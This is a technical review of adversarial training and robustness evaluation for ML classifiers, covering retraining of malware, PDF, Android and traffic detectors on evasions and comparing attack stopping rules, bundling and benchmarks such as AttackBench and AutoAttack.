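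Gradient updates avoid this. Charles and colleagues show that the number of steps grows only polynomially as the gap γ − α shrinks. Gradient descent on unaltered inputs eventually finds the classifier with the largest distances, but can take exponentially long to reach α. In experiments on artificial data and iris flower measurements, adversarial training reached a distance of α quickly, then improved more slowly.

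The simplest version of their proof uses a perceptron, which changes its weights only when an input is misclassified or too close to the boundary. If every input has length at most 1, training on whole-budget examples takes at most

$$\left(\frac{1+\alpha}{\gamma-\alpha}\right)^2$$

updates. Each update adds at least γ − α to the weights' component along the best classifier's direction, while their squared length grows by at most (1 + α)². After too many updates, that component would be larger than the weights' total length, which is impossible.

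Charles and colleagues don't analyse barely evasive examples, but the same argument covers them. Suppose the perceptron trains on the nearest boundary point of any correctly classified input less than α from the boundary, and on misclassified inputs as they are. Each update still adds at least γ − α in the right direction. A boundary point is perpendicular to the weights and no longer than the original input, so the squared length grows by at most 1. Training therefore ends within

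$$\left(\frac{1}{\gamma-\alpha}\right)^2$$

updates. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the limits are 196 updates for whole-budget examples and 100 for boundary points. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that boundary points are faster. They show that boundary points are sufficient in this setting and that strongly evasive examples do no great harm.

This qualifies the warning about budgets larger than the current distance. Early in training, α often exceeds that distance, so the attacked inputs cross the boundary, but gradient updates still succeed. The proof requires α to stay below γ, the distance that some classifier could achieve. A defender should therefore judge a budget mainly by the achievable distance, although the failed networks at a budget of 24 show that a gradual start can matter too.

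One boundary point gives less information about a network than about a linear model. It shows where the boundary is in only one direction, and an attacker with the full budget can look for another crossing. Searching with the full budget covers more of the permitted region, which may explain why stopping the search early reduces robustness in networks even though boundary points work in the linear case.

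*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gives each image its own budget and reports a test that supports this view. On CIFAR-100, the researchers compared using adaptive budgets from the start with using one fixed budget for all images before switching to adaptive ones. Starting with the fixed budget raised a wide network's accuracy under a 1,000-step attack from 13.71% to 24.36%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 75.48% to 68.80%. On an 18-layer network, accuracy under attack rose from 13.30% to 17.11%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 68.34% to 63.90%.

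A defender can also train on examples between the two extremes. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2022) stops the attack once the loss reaches a set minimum, instead of at the first misclassification. In a two-class detector, this is equivalent to setting a margin. A minimum loss of 0.69 stops the attack at the decision boundary, and a minimum loss of 5 takes it to a margin of about 5 if the budget allows.

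If attackers can use the whole budget and the model can learn to withstand it, the evidence favours training on the worst permitted inputs. Training on examples that stop at the first evasion makes more sense if accuracy on ordinary inputs matters more, or if standard training fails at the required budget.

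## Retraining deployed detectors on the attacks they missed

Before releasing a detector, a defender can generate as many attacked inputs as needed, label them correctly and, as in friendly or MMA training, control how far past the decision boundary they go. After release, attackers control that distance, and the defender can train only on evasions that someone has found and labeled. There may be few of these, and they may arrive late and be unrepresentative.

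### From a missed attack to the next one

A malicious file that gets past a detector may be discovered weeks later because it does damage or another product flags it. Once an analyst confirms that it is malicious, the defender adds it to the training data with the correct label and retrains the detector. The attacker notices that the file no longer gets through and prepares a new one against the updated detector. If nobody discovers the file, retraining can make matters worse, because a defender who treats accepted files as harmless will train the detector to keep accepting it.

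Pushing an evasive input further past the detector's boundary may keep it out of the retraining data. Analysts can't check everything, so the defender has to choose which inputs they label. Each month, the simulated defender in *REPLICANT* labelled the 400 Android apps the detector was least certain about. An evasive input right at the boundary would be among the first chosen. The detector would confidently accept one far past the boundary, so the defender would probably never look at it. The simulation didn't test this, because its updates included no attacked apps.

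In most retraining experiments, the researchers skip the step of discovering attacks by running the attack themselves and adding the results to the training data with the correct labels. Their findings therefore show what retraining can achieve when the defender finds and labels attacks reliably, and a real defender would probably do worse.

### Training on the attack itself or on a model of it

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, retrained detectors of malicious PDF files. Their main attack, EvadeML, makes many variants of a real malicious file and uses the detector's scores to choose which ones to modify further. It stops when the detector accepts a variant that still behaves maliciously, or after 20 generations. In each round, the researchers ran EvadeML on 40 malicious files, added the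 40 resulting files to the training data and retrained the detector.

For a detector called SL2013, this process ended after ten rounds, when EvadeML could no longer find an evasive variant of any of the 40 seeds. EvadeML kept finding many new evasions in the first few rounds and began to fail noticeably only after the sixth. The researchers then ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious files. It failed on 96% of them, compared with 16% before retraining, and the detector remained about as accurate on ordinary files.

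Most research on robust training uses feature-space attacks, which edit the features a detector computes from a file without building a file that has those features. Retraining SL2013 on such an attack raised its robustness to EvadeML from 16% to only 62%. The table gives the share of the 100 test files on which EvadeML failed.

| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature-space attack | Feature-space attack with essential features fixed |
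|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not applicable |

Tong and colleagues attribute the feature-space attack's weakness to changes that would stop the malware from working. They found that only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features were essential to keeping it working, and forbidding the attack to change them raised robustness to 87%. Without this restriction, the attack was already sufficient for PDFRate, which examines a file's content and metadata instead of its structure. A version of PDFRate that records only whether each feature is present withstood EvadeML on all 100 files without retraining.

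Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, found a larger gap. They studied a model from a commercial antivirus product that classifies programs using reports of their behavior when run. Their attack used reinforcement learning to discover, by trial and error, which changes to a report made the model less likely to flag it. The attack could make only changes that a working program could produce, and it stopped when the report evaded the model or when it reached a limit of 1,000 or 2,000 changes. These limits were generous, since an average report has about 1,000 entries.

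For 15 rounds, the researchers alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it on both original and altered reports. They added altered reports to the training data even if those reports had reached the limit without evading the detector. For comparison, they trained a model on gradient-based attacks. The table shows how often a newly trained agent evaded each model.

| Model | Training | Evasion, limit 1,000 | Evasion, limit 2,000 |
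|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or harmless | Original | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Malicious or harmless | Gradient-based attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Malicious or harmless | Feasible changes only | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Malware family | Original | 100% | 99.8% |
| Malware family | Gradient-based attacks | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Malware family | Feasible changes only | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that the final success rate was always 0, but in their results it was slightly above 0 at the larger limit. Accuracy on ordinary reports stayed at about 99%. But the malware came from only three families, so the model's task may have been unusually easy.

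The researchers edited the reports directly because this took 45 hours per training session, whereas running every altered program would have taken about seven years. A defender can skip running the programs because training needs only realistic features, while an attacker needs a program that works.

Training a detector on a real attack can leave it vulnerable to a different one. When Tong and colleagues attacked their EvadeML-trained detectors with MalGAN, a neural network that only adds features, robustness was 0% in most cases. Detectors trained on the feature-space attack with essential features fixed were 100% robust to MalGAN. A defender who sees only one attacker's evasions may therefore end up with a detector that is highly robust to that attacker but to few others.

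*REPLICANT* reports a similar limit when the attacker gains new options. The researchers trained detectors against attacks that used half of a list of permitted modifications. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time on average, but an attacker with the whole list succeeded 91.3% of the time.

### Old evasions and newly made ones

A retrained detector may catch nearly all the evasions it has already seen and still miss new ones. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that, throughout the 15 rounds, the retrained model correctly classified nearly all the altered reports that the previous agent had produced from held-out malware. The attack's success rate fell much more gradually when the agent could keep adapting to the model. Testing only on the previous agent's reports would have made the model look robust after a round or two.

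The attack in *REPLICANT* also learns a strategy by trial and error. Strategies fixed in advance succeeded 99.9% of the time against the original detectors but almost never against detectors trained on attacked apps. New strategies trained against these detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time on average. The two tests cover different periods and average the results differently, so comparing them only roughly measures how much the attacker gained by adapting.

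The same researchers added one round of new attacks to each monthly update to counter the loss of robustness they had seen after routine updates. This kept the fixed strategy's success rate at 0.6%. Over time, the detector performed almost as well on ordinary apps as one that received only routine updates.

In *NetGuise*, both sides retrain. The detector is a censor's classifier, which identifies an application from the sizes, directions and timing of its first 30 packets. The attack adds up to 30% more data and 50% more time to blocked traffic to make it look like a particular allowed application. A network trained on surrogates chooses all the changes at once to make the allowed application as likely as possible within the budget, rather than stopping at the first success.

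After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on the original data and an equal number of altered connections from that round, then trained a new attack against it. The attack's success rate fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after one round, and then to 52.4%, 46.8% and 43.5%. Each round helped the censor less than the one before, and the last lowered the rate by only 3.3 percentage points.

Retraining reduced the success rates of older attacks more. Amoeba and PANTS-BB started at about 60%, fell to about 30% after one round and ended below 18%. BAP fell to 5.5% after two rounds.

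These numbers depend on the experiment's setup. The censor discarded altered connections from earlier rounds, so old alterations may have worked again. It also appears to have trained on altered versions of the same connections used for testing, which would have helped it. The attacker saw all 30 packets before changing the first. In a separate test against a classifier that didn't adapt, an attacker who had to alter each packet before seeing the next succeeded only 33.2% of the time.

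Examining more packets also reduced evasion. A classifier that examined 50 packets instead of 30 cut the attack's original success rate from 82.4% to 43.6%, about as much as four rounds of retraining did, and remained accurate on ordinary traffic. However, the attack left the extra 20 packets unchanged, and a censor using this classifier has to wait for them before deciding.

### Variety and number of examples

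Detectors may also need to train on varied attacks, even if the attacks are all of the same kind. *REPLICANT* compares 15 rounds of training on its own attack, which stops at the first evasion, with 15 rounds on the Android attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, a greedy attack that always picks the modification that lowers the score most. Both attackers had full access to the detector and the same permitted modifications. The table gives the average success rate of newly run attacks against seven detectors.

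| Detectors trained on | Success of the new attack | Success of the greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| The new attack | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| The greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, training on the new attack protected detectors better than training on the greedy attack, even against the greedy attack itself. The worst case was a linear SVM, which the greedy attack still evaded 100% of the time after 15 rounds of training on that attack. The researchers explain that a greedy attack keeps reusing the same few modifications, so the detector learns to resist only those. Their own attack tries many combinations while it is still learning, and they added every evasion it found during that process to the training data.

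The comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, since collecting evasions throughout the learning process may also have produced more of them. The number of new evasions dropped sharply after five rounds, so the researchers doubled the amount of attack training every five rounds to keep it up. The extra protection also lowered the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, from 80.4% to 74.8% in the first month of use. Training on the greedy attack lowered it to 77.3%.

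*NetGuise* controls the quantity of training examples better. The classifier always trained on equal numbers of altered and original connections, so its gains didn't come from a growing collection of evasions. But the researchers drew the altered connections at random with replacement, so the number of distinct examples may have varied. BAP, the attack that fell to 5.5%, makes the same changes to every connection, and the researchers conclude that a classifier can fully learn such repetitive changes.

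Retraining on more examples doesn't help much if the examples are unsuitable. In the PDF study, ten rounds of retraining with EvadeML added at most 400 altered files. The feature-space attack apparently ran on all 5,586 malicious training files, yet retraining SL2013 with it gave much less protection against EvadeML than retraining with EvadeML did.

### What a defender learns from shallow and deep evasions

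An evasion far past the boundary might show that the detector wrongly accepts a large region, rather than only the small local error that an evasion just past the boundary might reveal. The linear example is a simple test of this. Suppose the defender knows one malicious input, (2, 1), and one harmless input, (−1, −1). After each evasion, the defender adds the altered input to the malicious examples and refits a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Two attackers head straight for the current boundary, but one always stops there and the other always uses the full budget of 3.

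| Evasions captured | Distance to boundary, smallest-change attacker | Distance to boundary, whole-budget attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.44 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 2.96 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 3.15 | No further evasion |

The deep evasions were more useful in the end, because it took only three of them, rather than four shallow ones, to move the boundary beyond the reach of an attacker with a budget of 3. But retraining on the first deep evasion made the original input easier to evade with. To flag that evasion while still accepting the harmless input, the boundary had to turn so far that the attacker could now evade more easily by raising the second feature instead of lowering it. The defender fixed this only after capturing an attack that exploited it.

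Either way, the boundary moved from 1.4 units to about 0.4 units from the harmless input, so other harmless inputs nearby could now cause false alarms. All these numbers depend on the harmless example used, and a neural network can correct an error in one place without turning its whole boundary.

None of the four retraining studies varies margin alone. Tong and colleagues come closest, because their feature-space attack minimises

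$$s(x')+\lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2^2,$$

where x′ is the altered input and λ sets the penalty for a large change. In the linear example, the attack changes the input by 5/(2λ). Lowering λ from 1.25 to 1 therefore increases the change from 2 to 2.5 and the margin from 0 to 2.5. When the researchers lowered λ from 0.05 to 0.005 for SL2013, the retrained detector became slightly more robust but clearly worse on ordinary files. That is weak evidence that deeper examples help, because the size of the change rose along with the margin.

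Comparing attacks with different stopping rules also leaves the effect of margin unclear. EvadeML usually stops soon after crossing the boundary, while the feature-space attack keeps lowering the score until it can't lower it further. Training on EvadeML gave SL2013 better protection against EvadeML, and training on the feature-space attack with essential features fixed gave better protection against MalGAN. But the two attacks also differ in which changes they can make and how many files they altered, so margin may have had little to do with either result.

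The traffic results don't support, as a general rule, the argument that a deep evasion helps the defender because its extra changes form a clearer pattern. Before any retraining, BAP added less data and less delay than the other learned attacks in *NetGuise*, averaging 21.4% and 16.1%, yet retraining cut its success rate by the largest proportion. The new attack added 26.1% more data and 38.2% more delay, and retained the most success. Amoeba added more of both than PANTS-BB, but the two ended at nearly the same success rate. The data and delay figures measure the size of the changes, not the margin, and they average over three datasets, while the retraining contest used only one. BAP's collapse suggests that extra changes give the defender a useful pattern mainly when the attacker makes the same ones every time.

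## Measuring robustness with each kind of attack

After retraining a detector, a defender needs to know whether it has become harder to evade. The usual test is to attack the detector and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. The result depends on which attack the defender runs and when it stops.

### One budget or all of them

In a fixed-budget test, the tester chooses one ε and attacks every test input within it, usually with a form of projected gradient descent. The result is the model's robust accuracy at that ε. An input that barely evades the detector counts the same as one that evades it by a large margin.

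A minimum-distance attack gives a number dᵢ for each input, the size of the smallest successful change it found. Inputs that the model misclassifies without any attack have a distance of 0. The tester can then work out robust accuracy at any budget by counting the inputs whose distance exceeds it:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[d_i>\varepsilon].$$

Suppose five inputs have minimum distances of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5. At ε = 2, the attacker can get the first three past the detector, including the one at exactly 2, so robust accuracy is 40%. At ε = 1 it is 60%, and at ε = 3 it is 20%. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a robustness curve, which falls in five steps from 100% to 0%. The area under the whole curve equals the average distance, 2.3.

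*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) uses "zero-confidence" to describe attacks that look for the closest boundary point, and recommends them because they measure a separate distance for each input.

### When the search fails

As Carlini and Wagner point out, an attack can only give an upper bound on a model's robustness, while a lower bound requires a proof. If an attack misses an evasive input, the model looks more robust than it is.

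In the example, if a fixed-budget attack at ε = 2 gets stuck on the input whose true distance is 1, the measured robust accuracy is 60% instead of 40%. If a minimum-distance attack finds a poor solution for the same input, at a distance of 2.5, the measured robust accuracy at ε = 2 is also 60%, and the attack's curve is too high everywhere between 1 and 2.5.

Stopping at the first success is harmless in a fixed-budget test but can overstate the distance needed to evade the detector. In the linear example, the attack that changed only the second feature stopped after a change of 2.5, although the boundary was 2 away. At a budget of 3, the tester correctly counts an evasion. On a robustness curve, the same result makes the detector look safe at budgets between 2 and 2.5.

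The effect can be large. Cinà and colleagues scored each attack in AttackBench from 0 to 100% by how close its changes came to the smallest found by any attack. One implementation of DeepFool, which stops at its first success, fooled CIFAR-10 networks on 98.6% of images under L2 but scored only 40.6%.

Removing the limit on ε helps reveal failed searches. With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class, so every attack should succeed. In AttackBench, one L2 attack succeeded on only 38.3% of CIFAR-10 images even without a limit, which indicates a problem with the attack rather than a strong defence. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Su and Zhu, 2020) also plots accuracy against attack strength. If accuracy is still falling as the attack gets more steps, the tester has probably stopped too soon.

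### Choosing the best attack for each input

Testers often run several attacks and report the error rate under each. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives a made-up example with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99%. An attacker would use the third attack, so the two lower rates can make the defence look more robust than it is.

Reporting only the highest error rate from any one attack is better, but that rate can still be far too low. If one attack fools the model only on the first of two inputs and another fools it only on the second, each has an error rate of 50%, yet an attacker who tries both on each input always succeeds. With n inputs and n attacks that each work on only one, different input, the highest error rate is 1/n, while the true rate is 100%.

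Goodfellow's remedy is attack bundling, which chooses the best result for each input before calculating the error rate. Running one attack from several random starting points is a simple form of bundling.

The method also works for distances if the tester keeps the smallest successful change to each input. The table shows two attacks on the same five inputs.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Bundled |
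|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 2 | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many attacks before committing to one. An attacker who doesn't know the input in advance and has to alter it quickly may have time for only one attack. If the defence gives random results, Goodfellow suggests choosing the version of the input that does best on average over repeated runs.

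The goal also determines how to divide a limited amount of computation. To maximise the number of errors, the tester should stop working on an input after the first success and spend the time on inputs that the model still classifies correctly. To measure distances, the tester has to keep working on inputs that the model already misclassifies, because a smaller change may also cause an error.

### Detectors that can refuse to decide

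If a classifier rejects inputs when its confidence is below a threshold, an attack has to produce a wrong answer with enough confidence to be accepted. Stopping at the first error would make such a defence look much stronger than it is.

Goodfellow recommends a maximum-confidence procedure for this case. It attacks each input once for every wrong class, raising the confidence in that class as far as the perturbation budget allows, and keeps the result with the highest confidence. According to the documentation for the *attacks module* in CleverHans, an attack library, this procedure gives the highest possible failure rate at every threshold above 50% if the underlying attack finds the best solution.

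The 50% condition matters when there are more than two classes. Above 50%, a wrong class that passes the threshold must also be the classifier's top prediction. With a threshold of 35%, an attacker could reach one input with 45% for a wrong class and 50% for the right one, and another with 40% for a wrong class and 30% for each of the other two. The procedure would choose the first, which the classifier labels correctly, although the second is an accepted error.

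The tester can show the result as a success-fail curve. For every threshold, the curve plots the success rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier accepts and labels correctly, against the failure rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that it accepts and labels wrongly. A good defence has a high success rate and a low failure rate.

For example, suppose a two-class model labels five ordinary inputs correctly with confidences of 99%, 97%, 95%, 85% and 70%. The maximum-confidence procedure raises the model's confidence in the wrong class to 98%, 92%, 80%, 60% and 30%, so it fools the model on the first four inputs. An attack that stops at the first error fools the model on the same four, but with confidence in the wrong class just above 50%.

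| Confidence threshold | Success on ordinary inputs | Failure, maximum-confidence attack | Failure, stopping at the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 75% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 96% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

With a threshold of 75%, 60% of attacks still get through, but a tester who stopped at the first error would conclude that the threshold defeats every attack.

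When attacking a single input, the tester doesn't need to know the threshold if it is at least 50%, because higher confidence in the wrong prediction is never worse. For a batch of inputs, knowing the threshold helps the tester decide where to spend computation. If the threshold is 90%, the first two inputs need no more work once they pass it, so the tester should spend the remaining computation on inputs whose wrong predictions are still below it, such as the one at 80%.

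Goodfellow tried this on a network for handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An attack with 1,000 steps was stronger than one with 40. Bundling the two with random noise was slightly stronger still, and adding several random starts for each attack strengthened the bundle further. He recommends judging a defence only by the curve for the strongest bundle.

Plain error and error with rejection can rank defences very differently. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained a classifier to become less confident the more an attack changes its input. Most attacks still changed the label, but the classifier's confidence fell towards an even split between the classes. With ordinary adversarial training, fewer attacks changed the label, but when they did, the classifier was generally confident in the wrong label.

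*Adversarial Frontiers* includes a CIFAR-10 model by Stutz that is probably the same defence. The model's robust accuracy there was 0% at the standard budgets under L1, L2 and L∞. This fairly measures its labels but doesn't show how many errors a confidence threshold would have rejected.

A threshold can also fail badly under attack. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tests a check that decides whether to accept a model's answers about images. Without an attack, the three thresholds tested accepted between 10% and 53% of wrong answers. Attacks made the check less reliable at all three. The error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all acceptance rates, rose from 0.30 on ordinary images to 0.80 on attacked ones.

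The maximum-confidence procedure assumes that more confidence always helps the attacker, so it is the wrong test for defences such as MagNet, which also reject inputs that look too unusual. For these defences, the tester should stop the attack only when an input passes every check, and count the inputs that do.

### What AttackBench measures

AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which allows 1,000 steps for an attack that uses one of each per step. The software counts the passes, halts the attack at the limit and keeps the smallest successful change found, whereas many attack programs return the last image they produced, even if an earlier one was better.

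Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. They left the weaker implementations out of the ImageNet tests. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest ε at which each attack succeeded. They combined the results of all the attacks to get the best known distance for each image.

An attack's optimality measures how close its robustness curve is to the curve for these best distances. If A is the area under the attack's curve, A* the area under the best curve, ρ₀ the accuracy without an attack and ε₀ the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, then

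$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-A^*},$$

with both areas measured up to ε₀. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

In the bundling example, ρ₀ is 1, ε₀ is 5 and A* is 2.3. Attack A has an area of 2.6 and an optimality of 2.4/2.7, or about 89%. Attack B has an area of 2.68 and an optimality of about 86%. The two attacks give the same robust accuracy at ε = 2, but A's distances are closer to the best distances overall.

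The table shows the highest-ranked attack for each norm, averaged over the networks.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Optimality | Best on ImageNet | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero | 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN, tied with APGD | 92.9% | DDN | 98.6% |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD | 97.6% | Targeted APGD | 99.2% |

σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are minimum-distance attacks. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, and its targeted version tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result. So a tester who wants distances doesn't always need an attack designed to find them. But searching over budgets takes time. For L1 on ImageNet, APGD took about three times as long as PDPGD, which scored only 0.7 percentage points lower.

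The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART ran the attack from five random starting points instead of one, so the attack used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets.

The common limit of 2,000 passes also affects the ranking. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally uses 10,000 steps and several runs to find its constant c, but here it had to do everything within that limit. It wasn't among the top five under L2. Other attacks did better within the limit, but they might not with unlimited time.

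No single attack matched the best distances on every image, which supports combining several. Hoak, Pauley, McDaniel and colleagues (2022) similarly broke known attacks into interchangeable parts and assembled 576 combinations to study what the best possible attacker could do.

### Combining minimum-distance attacks

Running every available attack takes a lot of compute, so *Adversarial Frontiers* looks for small combinations that nearly match the full set. The researchers started with seven minimum-distance attacks, including the fast minimum-norm attack and a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget during a single run. Most could also start from random points, and all could target any of the nine most likely wrong classes.

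They built each combination in steps, each time giving more passes to whichever attack would raise average optimality most per added pass, and stopped at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. Each larger combination includes the smaller ones, so a tester can start with 4,000 passes and continue later. Under L∞, 7,500 of the 12,000 passes in the largest combination go to the new version of APGD.

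The researchers chose the combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. They compared the combinations with AutoAttack, the standard bundle of attacks for fixed-budget tests. AutoAttack runs two versions of APGD with different losses, then a minimum-distance attack called FAB, then Square, a random search that needs no gradients. Once an attack succeeds on an image, AutoAttack doesn't run the remaining attacks on it, in line with Goodfellow's rule for maximising errors. It therefore needed about 200 passes per image against the weakest models but more than 7,000 against some of the strongest.

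The table compares the 12,000-pass combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 test models. The standard L∞ budgets are 8 gray levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

| Norm | Models where the combination was at least as good over the whole curve | Models where it was at least as good at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy at the standard budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
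| L1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The combinations did best under L2, where even the 4,000-pass version matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the standard budget. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest combination. Under L∞, the norm used in most published comparisons, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the standard budget and used fewer passes than the largest combination.

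The comparison over the whole curve may be a little unfair to AutoAttack. AutoAttack gives only one point per run, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve lies below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

The combinations have a more serious weakness against defences that hide or distort gradients. All their attacks follow gradients, so they may fail on such a model and make it look more robust than it is. AutoAttack includes Square, which doesn't use gradients, partly for this reason.

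### Rankings that change with the budget

Measuring robustness at a single budget can miss that two robustness curves cross. Suppose a second detector has distances of 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5 on the five inputs from the first example. Its robust accuracy is higher than the first detector's at ε = 2 (60% compared with 40%) but lower at ε = 3 (0% compared with 20%).

*Adversarial Frontiers* found that many models changed rank when the researchers ran AutoAttack at different budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

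Some of these moves may mean little, because several models were nearly tied. Under L∞, three CIFAR-10 models were within about one percentage point of each other at the standard budget. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 1.5 points, although testing every model on the same images makes comparisons somewhat more precise.

To avoid choosing a budget, the researchers rank models by the area under their curves, divided by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. Under L∞, a CIFAR-10 model by Gowal came first with 87.7%, ahead of one by Cui with 83.8%. At a budget of 8 gray levels, however, Cui's model had the higher robust accuracy, at 67.9% compared with 66.7%. Gowal's model ranked only 13th, 14th and 16th of 20 under L0, L1 and L2.

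Using the area also means choosing which budgets matter. In the small example, the first detector has the larger area, 2.3 against 2.1, but the second is better against an attacker limited to a change of 2. A defender who knows roughly how large a change attackers can make should compare the curves over that range.

The researchers also suggest that a defender can save computation by rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, because more passes can only lower the new model's curve. This shows that the new model can't beat the established model's current score, but it doesn't prove that the established model is truly more robust, because a better attack might lower its curve too.

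### Which stopping rule to use

If the target is unknown, Goodfellow suggests attacking several models and choosing, for each input, the version that fools the most of them. To measure transfer, the tester should hold back another model for the final count.

For later updates, the tester has to resubmit saved evasions instead of attacking each new version afresh.

| Question | When to stop working on an input | What to report |
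|---|---|---|
| How often can an attacker cause an error within a known budget? | At the first error within ε | Robust accuracy at ε, using the best attack for each input |
| How does the error rate depend on the budget? | When the computation runs out, after looking for ever smaller changes | Robustness curve from the smallest change to each input |
| How often does a detector with a known rejection threshold fail? | When the wrong answer passes the threshold and any other checks | Share of accepted errors, with the success rate on ordinary inputs |
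| Which rejection threshold should the defender choose? | When confidence in the wrong answer stops rising within ε | Success-fail curve |
| Will the attack work on an unknown target? | After using the budget to fool as many surrogates as possible, by a wide margin | Success rate on a model held back from the attack |
| Will an evasion survive a later update? | At several chosen margins, with changes of equal size | Share of the original evasions that still work after each update |
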